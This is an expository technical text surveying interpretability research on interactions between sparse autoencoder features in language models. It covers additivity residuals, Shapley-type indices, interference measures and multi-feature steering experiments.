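Even two parts of a single feature can interact. For each of 50 features, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the feature's contribution into a part along the activations' main direction of variation and a part at right angles to it, then removes each part separately and then the whole contribution. In Llama 3.1 8B, the separate effects on the model's loss added up to 0.727, less than the 0.825 from removing the whole contributions. In Pythia-6.9B, they added up to more, at 2.231 compared with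 1.992.

### The pair term

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure interactions among features that are already active on a prompt. They take a set $N$ of such features, keep a subset $S$ and remove the rest:

$$g(S) = F\Big(x - \sum_{i \in N \setminus S} a_i d_i\Big).$$

$g(N)$ is the output for the original activation vector, and $g(\varnothing)$ is the output after removing every feature in $N$. The reconstruction error and all features outside $N$ stay in place throughout.

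For two features, with all others in $N$ removed, the pair term is

$$g(\{i,j\}) - g(\{i\}) - g(\{j\}) + g(\varnothing).$$

It can change when other features are present. If $T$ is the set of other features that remain, the pair term becomes

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = g(T \cup \{i,j\}) - g(T \cup \{i\}) - g(T \cup \{j\}) + g(T),$$

and averaging it over all possible $T$ gives one number per pair. As Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain, a positive value means that the presence of one feature increases the other's contribution, and a negative value, which redundant features have, means that it reduces it.

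Averaging a pair term can hide strong interactions. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three features is present and 0 otherwise. The pair term for any two of them is −2 without the third and 2 with it, so its average is zero. Detecting this pattern requires a term for all three features together.

Other researchers use "interaction" differently. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steer one feature at a time and record which features become more active in the same layer and in each later one. They draw arrows from the steered feature to the five features in each layer whose activity increases most. If there is an arrow from A to B, the effects of the two features on the output can still be additive, because the effect of steering A alone already includes whatever A does through B.

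One of their results does suggest interactions in the sense used here. They tried to make Gemma 2 9B follow a supplied text that contradicted its own knowledge, and steering with certain single features corrected more answers than steering with all the candidate features together. If the effects were additive, the full set would have corrected at least as many answers as its best single feature, because no feature can correct fewer than zero answers. This inference holds only if each feature had the same strength in both tests, which is uncertain.

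*PolySAE* (2026) represents interactions within the SAE by adding products of features to the decoder. These products describe how features combine to form the activation vector, whereas the pair term also depends on how later layers process that vector.

### The additivity residual

A set of 16 features has 120 pairs and many more triples and larger groups. Ma and colleagues summarise all of their interactions with the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR). They approximate $g$ with a model of order $r$, which has one coefficient $\theta_B$ for every group $B$ of at most $r$ features and adds up the coefficients of all groups that are fully present:

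$$a(S) = \sum_{B \subseteq S,\ |B| \le r} \theta_B .$$

An order-1 model has a constant and one number per feature. An order-2 model also has one number per pair. If every subset $S$ is equally likely and $\Pi_r g$ is the order-$r$ model with the smallest mean squared error, the residual is

$$\mathrm{SAR}_r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(S) - \Pi_r g(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(g(S))} .$$

$\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is 0 if the features' effects are perfectly additive. It is 1 if an additive model predicts no better than a constant.

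Suppose that the output is 0 with neither of two features, 1 with either one and 4 with both. The pair term is $4 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 2$. The mean response is 1.5 and the variance is

$$\frac{(-1.5)^2 + (-0.5)^2 + (-0.5)^2 + 2.5^2}{4} = 2.25 .$$

The best additive model predicts −0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5. Each prediction is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25 and $\mathrm{SAR}_1 = 0.25/2.25 = 1/9$.

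$\mathrm{SAR}_1$ uses the best additive model, so it is a lower limit on the error from summing separately measured effects, and the actual error can be several times larger. In the example, adding each feature separately gives an effect of 1 for each and predicts 2 for the pair, but the true response is 4. The mean squared error over the four feature combinations is then $2^2/4 = 1$, or 44% of the variance. Starting with both features and ablating each one separately gives an effect of 3 for each, which predicts $4 - 6 = -2$ for the empty set and has the same mean squared error. The best additive model has a lower error because it gives each feature an effect of 2, the average of its effects with and without the other feature.

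### Splitting the variance by order

Ma and colleagues prove that $\mathrm{SAR}_r$ equals the share of the variance that comes from interactions of more than $r$ features. Let $u_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is present and −1 if it is not, and for a group $B$ let $u_B$ be the product of its members' values. When an independent coin flip decides whether to keep each feature, these products are uncorrelated with each other. The response can then be written as

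$$g(S) = \sum_B c_B\, u_B(S), \qquad c_B = \mathbb{E}[g(S)\, u_B(S)] .$$

The product $u_i u_j$ is 1 when both features are present or both absent, and −1 otherwise. Averaging $g\,u_i u_j$ over the four cases therefore gives a quarter of the pair term, and averaging over the other features gives $c_{\{i,j\}} = \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{ij}(T)]$. Each further feature in a group multiplies the factor in front of the expectation by one half.

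Because the products are uncorrelated, the variance is the sum of the squared coefficients. The best order-$r$ model keeps the terms for groups of up to $r$ features, which leaves

$$\mathrm{SAR}_r = \frac{\sum_{|B| > r} c_B^2}{\sum_{|B| \ge 1} c_B^2} .$$

In the example, each feature has an average effect of 2 and a coefficient of 1, while the pair has a coefficient of $2/4 = 1/2$. The variance is $1 + 1 + \tfrac14 = 2.25$, and the pair accounts for one ninth of it, as before.

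Squaring the coefficients removes their signs. The pair term is −1 if either of two features is enough to produce a response of 1, and 1 if both are needed, but the residual is 1/3 in both cases. A large SAR can therefore occur whether features reinforce or replace each other, and one has to look at the pair terms to tell which.

Ma and colleagues also prove a version for features kept with some other probability. They still need independence, because without it the products would be correlated and the variance would no longer split into separate parts.

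Researchers had already used this expansion to study which words in a prompt jointly influence a language model. *SPEX* (2025) reports that the model's response to masking words depends mainly on a few low-order terms. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that important high-order interactions usually occurred alongside important interactions among smaller groups of the same words. If SAE features interact in the same way, patterns like the odd-number example are rare, and a model with pairwise terms will capture most of what an additive model misses.

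### A bound on ranking errors

Someone choosing between subsets may need only the order of their effects. Ma and colleagues therefore define an ordering error for a model $a$. They draw two subsets $S$ and $T$ at random, write $\Delta g$ for the actual difference in response and $\Delta a$ for the predicted one, and compute

$$\mathcal{E}(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta g)^2\, \mathbf{1}\{\Delta g\,\Delta a \le 0\}\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)} .$$

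Only pairs of subsets that the model puts in the wrong order, or wrongly predicts to be equal, add to this error. Reversing two subsets with very different responses counts for much more than reversing two similar ones. The theorem is that the ordering error of the best order-$r$ model is at most $\mathrm{SAR}_r$, and the proof takes three steps:

1. Let $e = g - a$ be the model's prediction error. Then $e(S) - e(T) = \Delta g - \Delta a$.
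2. If the model gets the order wrong, $\Delta g$ and $\Delta a$ have opposite signs or $\Delta a$ is zero. Their difference is then at least as large as $\Delta g$ itself, so $(\Delta g)^2 \le (e(S) - e(T))^2$.
3. The average of $(e(S) - e(T))^2$ over independent subsets is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(e)$. Dividing by $2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)$ gives $\mathcal{E}(a) \le \mathrm{Var}(e)/\mathrm{Var}(g)$, which is $\mathrm{SAR}_r$ for the best order-$r$ model.

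The additive model can rank subsets well even when its residual is large. In the example with responses of 0, 1, 1 and 4, it makes no ordering mistakes, although its residual is 1/9. The bound was also very loose in the experiments. For pronouns in Llama 3.1 8B, the median residual was 0.082, while the additive model's median ordering error was 0.0036. A small average error does not guarantee that the model finds the best subset, since it may still misplace the top few subsets.

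### Estimating the residual

Ma and colleagues select the 16 features with the largest activations at one layer and token position of each prompt. Testing all $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ subsets of these features would take too long for thousands of prompts, so they sample 384 subsets and run the language model on each. They fit the order-1 and order-2 models to 256 of the responses and test the predictions on the remaining 128. The order-1 model has 17 coefficients (a constant and one per feature), and the order-2 model adds one for each of the 120 pairs, for a total of 137. The estimated SAR is the mean squared error on the test subsets divided by the variance of their responses.

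The estimator passed two basic checks. It recovered the correct residuals of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for artificial responses. When Ma and colleagues replaced the later layers with a linear function of the edited vector, which cannot produce interactions, the median estimates were below $10^{-12}$.

The estimates for real models also include fitting error, which matters a lot with 137 coefficients and only 256 responses. If the omitted higher-order terms behave like random noise, the test error of a least-squares fit with $k$ coefficients and $n$ responses is larger than that of the best possible model by a factor of about

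$$1 + \frac{k}{n - k - 1} .$$

This formula closely matches what happened when Ma and colleagues varied the number of fitting subsets:

| Fitting subsets | Estimated $\mathrm{SAR}_2$ | Relative to 256 subsets | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.0307 | 3.36 | 3.34 |
| 192 | 0.0152 | 1.66 | 1.64 |
| 224 | 0.0110 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| 256 | 0.0092 | 1 | 1 |

At 256 subsets, the factor is 2.16 with pairs and 1.07 without them. The true $\mathrm{SAR}_2$ is therefore probably less than half of the reported value, so pairs explain more than reported. For example, Ma and colleagues estimate that pairs account for 28% of the first-order residual in Gemma 3 4B's number comparisons. Dividing both residuals by their factors raises this share to about 65%. Ma and colleagues caution against treating the fitted second-order residual as a precise estimate.

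Rank fidelity, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual responses on the test subsets, is more stable than the residual measure $\mathrm{SAR}_1$. Across five new samples of subsets for the same prompts, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ typically varied by 13.7% for a given prompt, but rank fidelity varied by only 0.37%.

### The size of the interactions

The main experiments cover six behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

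- repeating a name (simple copying)
- subject-verb agreement
- choosing a gendered pronoun in a biography
- recalling facts from a dataset called CounterFact
- the task with Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues had used
- deciding whether one number is greater than another

The output is usually the difference between the logits of two possible answers. There are 57 settings, counting several layers per model and some runs of simple copying in four smaller models.

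The median $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ was positive in all 57, which is unsurprising because the estimate cannot be negative and the models are nonlinear. The size of the residual is more informative. At one fairly late layer in each of the three main models, it ranged from 0.015 for the Mary-and-John task in Mistral to 0.082 for pronouns in Llama. An additive model therefore explained about 92% to 98% of the variance, even with its fitting error.

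One reason for the small residuals may be that many parts of a language model respond almost linearly to single features. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines how features entering a feed-forward layer affect the features leaving it, in three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The second derivative was practically zero for the vast majority of these connections. This evidence is indirect because the paper measures curvature along one feature at a time and uses SAEs trained to have few such connections.

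Adding pair terms to the additive model raised average rank fidelity from 0.9782 to 0.9959, with improvements in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The absolute gain is small because additive models already ranked subsets well, but it closed about four fifths of the gap to a perfect ranking.

Any model with 120 extra coefficients might have an advantage, so Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the pair terms with 120 randomly chosen terms for groups of three. Pairs gave better rankings in all 18 combinations. For pronouns in Llama, median rank fidelity was 0.990 with pairs and 0.952 with the random triples. This control shows that the pair terms are useful, but not that triples are unimportant, because a fit with only 120 of the 560 possible triples would miss most third-order structure even if it were strong.

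Ma and colleagues also found that the additive model had lower rank fidelity on prompts with a higher $\mathrm{SAR}_1$. In Mistral, for example, rank fidelity fell from 0.994 in the tenth of prompts with the lowest residuals to 0.941 in the tenth with the highest. Some relationship is almost inevitable because both quantities come from the same model's errors on the same test subsets.

### Learned features and random rotations

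The small residuals might come entirely from the later layers, in which case any way of dividing up the activation vector would give residuals just as small. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 feature contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. If the columns of a matrix $D$ are the contributions $a_i d_i$, the mixtures are the columns of $DQ$, where $Q$ is a random rotation that preserves their sum. The mixtures span the same subspace and have the same sum, so keeping or removing all of them gives the same two activation vectors as before, and only the intermediate subsets give different ones.

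The table shows the median $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ for the SAE features, followed by the value for the rotations:

| Behaviour | Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Mistral 7B, layer 24 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple copying | 0.041 / 0.083 | 0.023 / 0.058 | 0.059 / 0.166 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.033 / 0.076 | 0.0218 / 0.1196 | 0.019 / 0.070 |
| Pronouns | 0.039 / 0.081 | 0.024 / 0.141 | 0.109 / 0.149 |
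| CounterFact | 0.056 / 0.094 | 0.055 / 0.133 | 0.080 / 0.138 |
| Mary and John | 0.021 / 0.024 | 0.016 / 0.038 | 0.049 / 0.079 |
| Greater than | 0.022 / 0.032 | 0.065 / 0.066 | 0.063 / 0.178 |

How the activation vector is divided affects the residual. The SAE features had a lower median residual than the rotations in all 18 comparisons. The difference was largest for agreement and pronouns in Mistral, where the rotations' residual was more than five times as large, and negligible for Mistral's number comparisons.

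It is less clear that the SAE features did better because they correspond to meaningful parts of the computation. Suppose that each feature present adds a number $b_i$ to a total $t$, and that the output is $t + ct^2$. The pair term for features $i$ and $j$ is then $2c\,b_i b_j$. A rotation leaves $\sum_i b_i^2$ unchanged but usually spreads it more evenly over the 16 contributions. This increases the sum of the squared pair terms, while the variance explained by single features stays the same. A dictionary in which one feature dominates would therefore do better than its rotations even if none of its features corresponded to a meaningful part of the computation.

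Rotations may also create less natural activation vectors. Removing a mixture can push some features below zero or above their original activation, whereas removing an SAE feature only sets that feature to zero. Comparing the SAE's contributions with random ones of the same sizes would help separate these explanations from the one Ma and colleagues favour.

### Change with depth

In eight of nine comparisons between an early and a late layer, the median $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ was lower in the late layer:

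| Behaviour | Gemma 3 4B, layers 9 and 29 | Mistral 7B, layers 8 and 24 | Llama 3.1 8B, layers 8 and 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple copying | 0.112 → 0.012 | 0.177 → 0.020 | 0.200 → 0.256 |
| CounterFact | 0.172 → 0.076 | 0.266 → 0.055 | 0.282 → 0.092 |
| Mary and John | 0.226 → 0.073 | 0.127 → 0.015 | 0.215 → 0.177 |

An edit in a late layer passes through fewer nonlinear steps before it reaches the output, which leaves less opportunity for interactions. The rotations' residuals also fell in eight of nine comparisons, which supports this explanation and means that at least part of the trend is not specific to the SAE features. Still, the features had lower residuals than the rotations in all 33 comparisons across the sampled layers.

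The share of the residual that pairs explained rose in all nine comparisons. In Mistral's Mary-and-John task, it rose from 34% to 76%, so interactions in the late layer were weaker and simpler.

In Llama, later layers did not always have weaker interactions. For number comparisons, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ fell from 0.323 at layer 8 to 0.056 at layer 21, then rose to 0.215 at layer 27. A user who chose the latest layer to avoid interactions would have gotten almost four times the residual of layer 21.

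### The link to reconstruction quality

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately even when its features' effects are not additive. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 3 1B on three behaviours. They measured how often the additive model wrongly predicted whether removing a set of features would raise or lower the output. This error rate's correlation with reconstruction error was between −0.114 and −0.013, while its correlation with $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ was between 0.269 and 0.430.

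This comparison favours SAR, because the residual and the wrong predictions come from the same additive model. The experiment also keeps the reconstruction error in place for every subset, so an inaccurate SAE does no direct damage. An experiment that runs the model on the reconstruction alone might show a stronger link.

### What the residual depends on

SAR is a property of an experiment, and several choices can change its value for the same SAE:

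The medians differed between the two sets of prompts. The rotation experiment used the first 100 prompts in a fixed order, and the main results used all 1,000. The median for pronouns in Mistral was 0.024 in the rotation experiment and 0.049 in the main results. The median for the Mary-and-John task in Gemma was also twice as high in the main results.

Multiplying the output by a constant doesn't change SAR, but switching from logits to probabilities does. For CounterFact, Ma and colleagues used only the correct answer's logit instead of the difference between two logits. A single logit includes changes that affect all tokens equally. These changes don't affect the model's choice, but they may have contributed to the relatively high residuals for that behaviour. SAR is also relative to the variance, so it can be large for a set of features that barely affects the output.

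When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ fell in eight of nine settings, as expected from the cross term at the start of the section. That term grows with the square of the edits' size, like the curvature error of attributions, so halving the edits should cut its share of the variance to about a quarter if pair terms dominate. For the same reason, interactions should become more important at high steering strengths. In the paper's one steering experiment, the estimated residual was 0.64.

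The measured interaction depends on which features are selected. The most active features may not be the ones that influence the output most. Features outside the selected set stay in place, and if one of them is redundant with a selected feature, their interaction does not appear in the residual. Increasing the set from 6 to 20 features in Gemma 3 1B raised the median $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ from 0.046 to 0.087 for number comparisons and from 0.021 to 0.032 for simple copying.

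All the removal experiments edit one layer at one token position. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReSAE* that replacing activations at several layers at once can cause interactions that single-layer tests do not predict. A low SAR at each of two layers therefore does not guarantee that the effects of editing both will be additive.

### Shapley-type indices

The pair term also appears in research that divides the credit for an output among features. The Shapley value, from game theory, adds the features one by one in every possible order and gives each feature its average contribution. In the example with responses of 0, 1, 1 and 4, each feature contributes 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so each receives 2. These values sum to 4, the full difference between the responses with no features and with both. Tsai and colleagues call this property efficiency.

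When pairs receive credit as well as individuals, efficiency and the other standard requirements no longer determine a unique index. Tsai and colleagues illustrate this with eleven people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation, for a total of $11 - 55 \times 0.1 = 5.5$. The index from *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) gives each person zero, because one person alone achieves nothing. The 55 pairs share the entire 5.5, so each pair receives $+0.1$ even though its members work badly together. Faith-Shap, the index that Tsai and colleagues propose, gives each person about 0.95 and each pair about −0.09.

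Averaging the pair term equally over all backgrounds gives the Banzhaf interaction index. Tsai and colleagues show that this index is also the pair coefficient in the best order-2 model when all subsets count equally. SAR measures what such a model leaves unexplained. This residual can't be calculated from the coefficients alone, because higher-order interactions can change it without changing any of them.

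Shapley values and Faith-Shap come from a fit with different weights, which force the model to be exact for the empty and full sets. In the two-feature example, this fit predicts 0, 2, 2 and 4, with a mean squared error of 22% of the variance, twice that of the best additive model. It makes sense for explaining the total for the full set, but is worse for predicting how an arbitrary subset will behave.

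Shapley values can also mislead when the aim is to discard features. If either of two features is enough to produce a response of 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.5, although removing either one alone changes nothing. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) therefore replaces the average contribution with the smallest one and discards a feature if that is zero. It suggests that the method could also be applied to SAE features, on the assumption that a feature that adds nothing to a small set will add nothing to a larger one. If a behaviour needs two features together, this assumption fails and the method would discard both.

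## Near-orthogonal directions and independent control

Steering one feature can affect another even when they represent separate concepts and their decoder directions are almost at right angles, because the angle measures only one of three things that can link them. Overlap is the cosine similarity of their directions, $d_i^\top d_j$, and depends only on the dictionary. Co-activation is how often and how strongly both features are active on the same text, so it depends on the data. Interaction is the part of their joint effect that the separate effects do not account for, and it depends on the layers after the edit.

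Two features with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ don't overlap, but they interact if the output is $x_1 x_2$. If the output is linear, no two features interact, even if they point in the same direction. The small-edit formula for interactions from the previous section follows the cosine similarity for all pairs only if the output curves equally in every direction.

Independent control also requires that steering towards one concept does not change the others. Suppose that later layers compute a score $x_1$ for one concept and $x_1 + x_2$ for another. The features $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are orthogonal and their effects add exactly, but steering along $(1, 0)$ raises both scores. Changing only the first score requires steering along $(1, -1)$, which has a cosine similarity of −0.71 with the second feature, so isolating a concept can require directions that overlap.

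### Effective interference

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine overlap and co-activation in a single measure. The effective interference between two features is

$$I_{ij} = (d_i^\top d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j] = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity, $\pi_{ij}$ the share of inputs on which both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ the average product of their activations on those inputs. Features with a similarity of 0.5 that are both active on one input in a thousand, with an average product of 20, have an interference of 0.01. So do features with a similarity of 0.05 that are both active on a tenth of inputs with an average product of 2.

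The measure comes from expanding the average squared length of the SAE's reconstruction. Each feature contributes one term, and each pair of features contributes $2I_{ij}$. Costa and Tolooshams call a positive pair term constructive because it lengthens the reconstruction, and a negative one destructive because it shortens it.

Several types of SAE were trained on Pythia-160M. In the most constrained version, the encoder and decoder share the same unit-length directions and the encoder has no bias. Overlap across the whole dictionary increased during training, while effective interference fell from its peak. Training separated the features that are active together and let the others overlap.

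In SAEs with a separate encoder, by contrast, features that were often and strongly active together tended to have positively aligned decoder directions, and the constructive and destructive terms together amounted to 40–50% of the reconstruction's squared length. But within such a pair, one feature's encoder direction was usually almost orthogonal to the other's decoder direction. Adding $s\,d_j$ changes the input to feature $i$'s activation function by $s\,w_i^\top d_j$, where $w_i$ is feature $i$'s encoder direction, so feature $i$'s SAE activation may barely change even if the two decoder directions overlap.

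Costa and Tolooshams warn that constructive and destructive interference do not imply anything about causal relevance or the model's later behaviour. This is because the interference formula does not include the layers after the SAE. The measure also describes natural text, while steering can jointly activate two features that never occur together in such text. Their interference is zero by definition, but their joint effect could be large.

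### Sentences with four known concepts

To test whether separate features allow separate control, researchers need text labeled with every relevant concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) generates such text with a grammar that labels each sentence for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The grammar produced 382,884 sentences for training SAEs and 1,007 for testing them.

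In the training sentences, the correlation between two concept values, such as "positive" and "science", was set anywhere from 0 to 1. In the test sentences, the concepts were uncorrelated. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, stayed the same throughout, so any effect of the correlation comes from the SAE's training.

The study compared four types of SAE with public SAEs, single neurons and supervised probes. ReLU SAEs set negative activations to zero, while Top-K SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest ones. SpADE makes weaker assumptions about the geometry of concepts. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) learn from the differences between the activations of two sentences.

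Each concept value was matched to the feature whose activation correlated most strongly with it in training, and the correlation was measured again on the test sentences. Probes did much better than any SAE. Most methods, including probes, got worse when the correlation between two concept values in training exceeded 0.5, while SSAEs held up until the two values were perfectly correlated.

They also measured separation in two directions. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of feature $i$'s importance in predicting the concepts that belongs to concept $j$. The feature's disentanglement is

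$$D_i = 1 - H(P_{i\cdot}),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, scaled so that its maximum is 1. A feature that helps to predict only one concept scores 1. Completeness applies the same formula to the features that predict a given concept. Disentanglement was high and completeness low, so most features belonged to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Probes that could use only a limited number of SAE features needed at least ten before further ones stopped helping much.

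### How far steering moves the other concepts

High disentanglement suggests that steering a feature should affect only its own concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this with probes on the model's final layer. For each concept value, they chose the feature with the highest attribution and clamped it at five times its largest activation, keeping the reconstruction error in place.

Let $\Delta_j(i)$ be the change in the log-probability of value $j$ when they steer with the feature for value $i$. The two scores are

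$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_i(i)|}{\sum_j |\Delta_j(i)|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_i(i)|}{\sum_j |\Delta_i(j)|},$$

where $j$ runs over the values of the other concepts. Selectivity is high if a feature moves only its own concept, and independence is high if no other feature moves that concept. The table shows the averages for training correlations of 0.1 and 0.9.

| SAE | Independence, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Independence, Gemma 2 2B | Selectivity, Gemma 2 2B |
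|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.29 / 0.36 | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.25 / 0.32 |
| SSAE | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.33 / 0.62 | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.30 / 0.25 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that steering generally affects many concepts, despite the high disentanglement. The best individual features did much better than average, reaching a selectivity of 1.21 in Gemma at the lower correlation.

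The averages look worse than they are because the denominator sums the movement of all competing values. The four concepts have eleven values, so each value has seven to nine competitors from other concepts. If steering moved the target and its competitors equally, selectivity would be about 0.125. A selectivity of 0.30 means that the target moved roughly 2.4 times as much as the average competitor.

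Log-probabilities also give more weight to unwanted effects than to intended ones. Raising the target's probability from 0.25 to 1 changes its logarithm by only 1.4, while lowering another value's probability from 0.5 to 0.01 changes it by 3.9. The scores cover only SAE features, so they do not measure how many concepts a random push of the same size would move. Still, a feature that moves its target only 2.4 times as much as unrelated concepts is far from controlling that target independently.

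Stronger correlations in the training data mostly left the scores unchanged or raised them, so those correlations are probably not the cause. The language model may link the concepts itself, for example because news reports in its training data were mostly in the past tense. A better dictionary would not remove such a link from the later layers.

### Additive effects without independence

Mueller and colleagues then steered with two features at once, one for the target concept and one for an unrelated concept. Adding the features' separate effects predicted the change in the target's log-odds with an $R^2$ of 0.93 to 1.00, even with a training correlation of 0.9. The features therefore had side effects but almost no interaction, as in the example with scores of $x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$. This fits the small additivity residuals that Ma and colleagues measured for ablations.

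Part of the result follows from the set-up. SSAEs work at the final layer, where the probes also take their readings, and the effects of edits at a linear probe's own layer add exactly. The other SAEs work at the middle layer, so their results are more informative. But if the unrelated feature affects the target much less than the target's own feature does, the sum of their separate effects will be close to their combined effect even if the two interact.

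Additive effects do not imply that two features act on non-overlapping subspaces. If the later layers respond linearly, two features that point in the same direction also have perfectly additive effects. Mueller and colleagues nevertheless use the term "disjointness" for additive effects and take them as evidence that the subspaces do not overlap.

### A feature whose effect reverses

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that steering one feature at one strength is too narrow a test. In their grid, they vary the strength and steer with a single feature, several features together or a random direction. They applied the grid to the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

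Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen started from the narrow vocabulary that models such as Qwen use to answer personal questions. When asked questions such as what fascinates it, Qwen used at least one of eight words, including "consciousness" and "existence", in 82% of answers, compared with 0.3% of answers about recipes and repairs. They then looked for features that were more active on answers to personal questions and labelled each feature based on the texts that activated it most.

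One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer", for phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts". The steering test used eight questions about the model's identity, with 96 answers at each steering strength. Lexical diversity is the share of distinct words in a text, reported here relative to unsteered answers.

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
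| Answers flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Lexical diversity | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Strengthening a disclaimer feature to 500 unexpectedly removed more than half of the disclaimers. The model instead wrote in a contemplative voice, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Most of these texts kept repeating the same phrases, and only 12 of the 96 passed a test for repetition and varied vocabulary. The usual detector flagged none of them because it checks only for very short texts, words repeated back to back and long runs of one character. Perplexity doesn't catch this repetition either, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

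Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen present a Gemma feature with a similar label as a cleaner example. At a strength of −200, all answers used a collective "we", compared with 5.6% without steering, and the text stayed as varied as before. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% as the feature grew weaker, as its label predicts, so this is not a reversal. The answers that still had disclaimers also used the collective "we".

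The only real reversal is therefore the one in Qwen, where most of the text was poor. A screen of 50 Qwen features flagged one other candidate, but it produced only strings of disconnected words. The screen's rule also could not detect the disclaimer feature's switch, so the screen does not show how common reversals are. The results show that a user should try several strengths and check the text for recycled phrases.

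### Three features suppressed together

For the joint test, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined the disclaimer feature with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. The pairwise cosine similarities were −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. They subtracted all three directions at a strength of 500 while Qwen answered three personal questions and three practical ones (how to make tomato soup, how to change a tyre and how a car engine works).

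Subtracting one feature at this strength left the practical answers intact. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted pairs, most recipes and tyre instructions stayed readable, but every pair broke the explanation of the engine. When they subtracted all three, the model often kept the format of a recipe but filled it with invented codes, such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)". A detector for such placeholders flagged 7 of 72 answers, four of them soup recipes.

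To test whether any three features would do this, they formed five other triples from features that are active on practical answers but not specific to personal ones. Each triple gave an edit of nearly the same total size, and none of the 360 answers contained placeholders.

The usual detector flagged 8.3% to 54.2% of the unrelated triples' answers as broken, compared with 4.2% for the original triple. The original triple's damage was therefore of a particular kind, but not more frequent. The placeholder detector also matches "Vc." followed by a number, a pattern that appears in the original triple's output, so the test may be biased toward that triple.

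Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for "grounded composition", their term for filling a text's structure with sensible content. But negative steering is not ablation, and here it almost certainly subtracted far more than was needed to remove the features. The philosophy feature's average activation was only about 12 higher on personal answers than on practical ones, and they subtracted 500.

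### Why the total size of the edit matters

Steering with several features at the same strength moves the activation vector further than steering with one. For $n$ features with directions of length one, the combined direction has length

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \Big\rVert = \sqrt{n + 2\sum_{i<j} d_i^\top d_j}\,.$$

The sum of three orthogonal unit vectors has norm $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. The three Qwen feature directions overlap slightly, so their sum has norm 1.91, and subtracting each at a strength of 500 moves the activation vector by about 956. Subtracting one feature at 500 is a much smaller edit, so any difference between their effects could be due to size alone. A fair comparison would subtract the single feature at a strength of about 1000.

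The next table includes that comparison where Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran it. "Broken" means flagged by the usual detector. Every row except the placeholder row covers only practical answers.

| Model, strength and measure | Three features | One feature, same strength | One feature, same total size | Random direction, same total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, −500, placeholders | 9.7% | – | 1.1% | 0.25% |
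| Qwen, 500, philosophical words | 88.9% | 0% | 55.6% | – |
| Gemma, 200, broken | 58.3% | 0% | – | 1.7% |
| Llama, −10, broken | 20.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Llama, −10, lexical diversity | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Llama, 10, lexical diversity | 0.42 | 1.09 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that subtracting one feature in Llama reduced diversity as much as subtracting three together at the same total size. It also broke a similar share of answers, given the small sample of 24 per condition, so size could account for the joint effect. But adding the three features together reduced diversity far more than adding one at the same total size. In Qwen, size accounted for more than half of the apparent joint effect on philosophical words. They did not run the matched comparison in Gemma, but one feature at a strength of 400 broke 38.9% of answers, so size probably explains part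 of the gap between joint and single-feature steering there too.

The placeholder result in Qwen is the best evidence for a joint effect when features are subtracted. Subtracting one feature at the same total size produced placeholders in 1 of 90 answers, and Fisher's exact test on the counts gives $p \approx 0.02$. But the test assumes independent answers, and most of the placeholders came from a single prompt.

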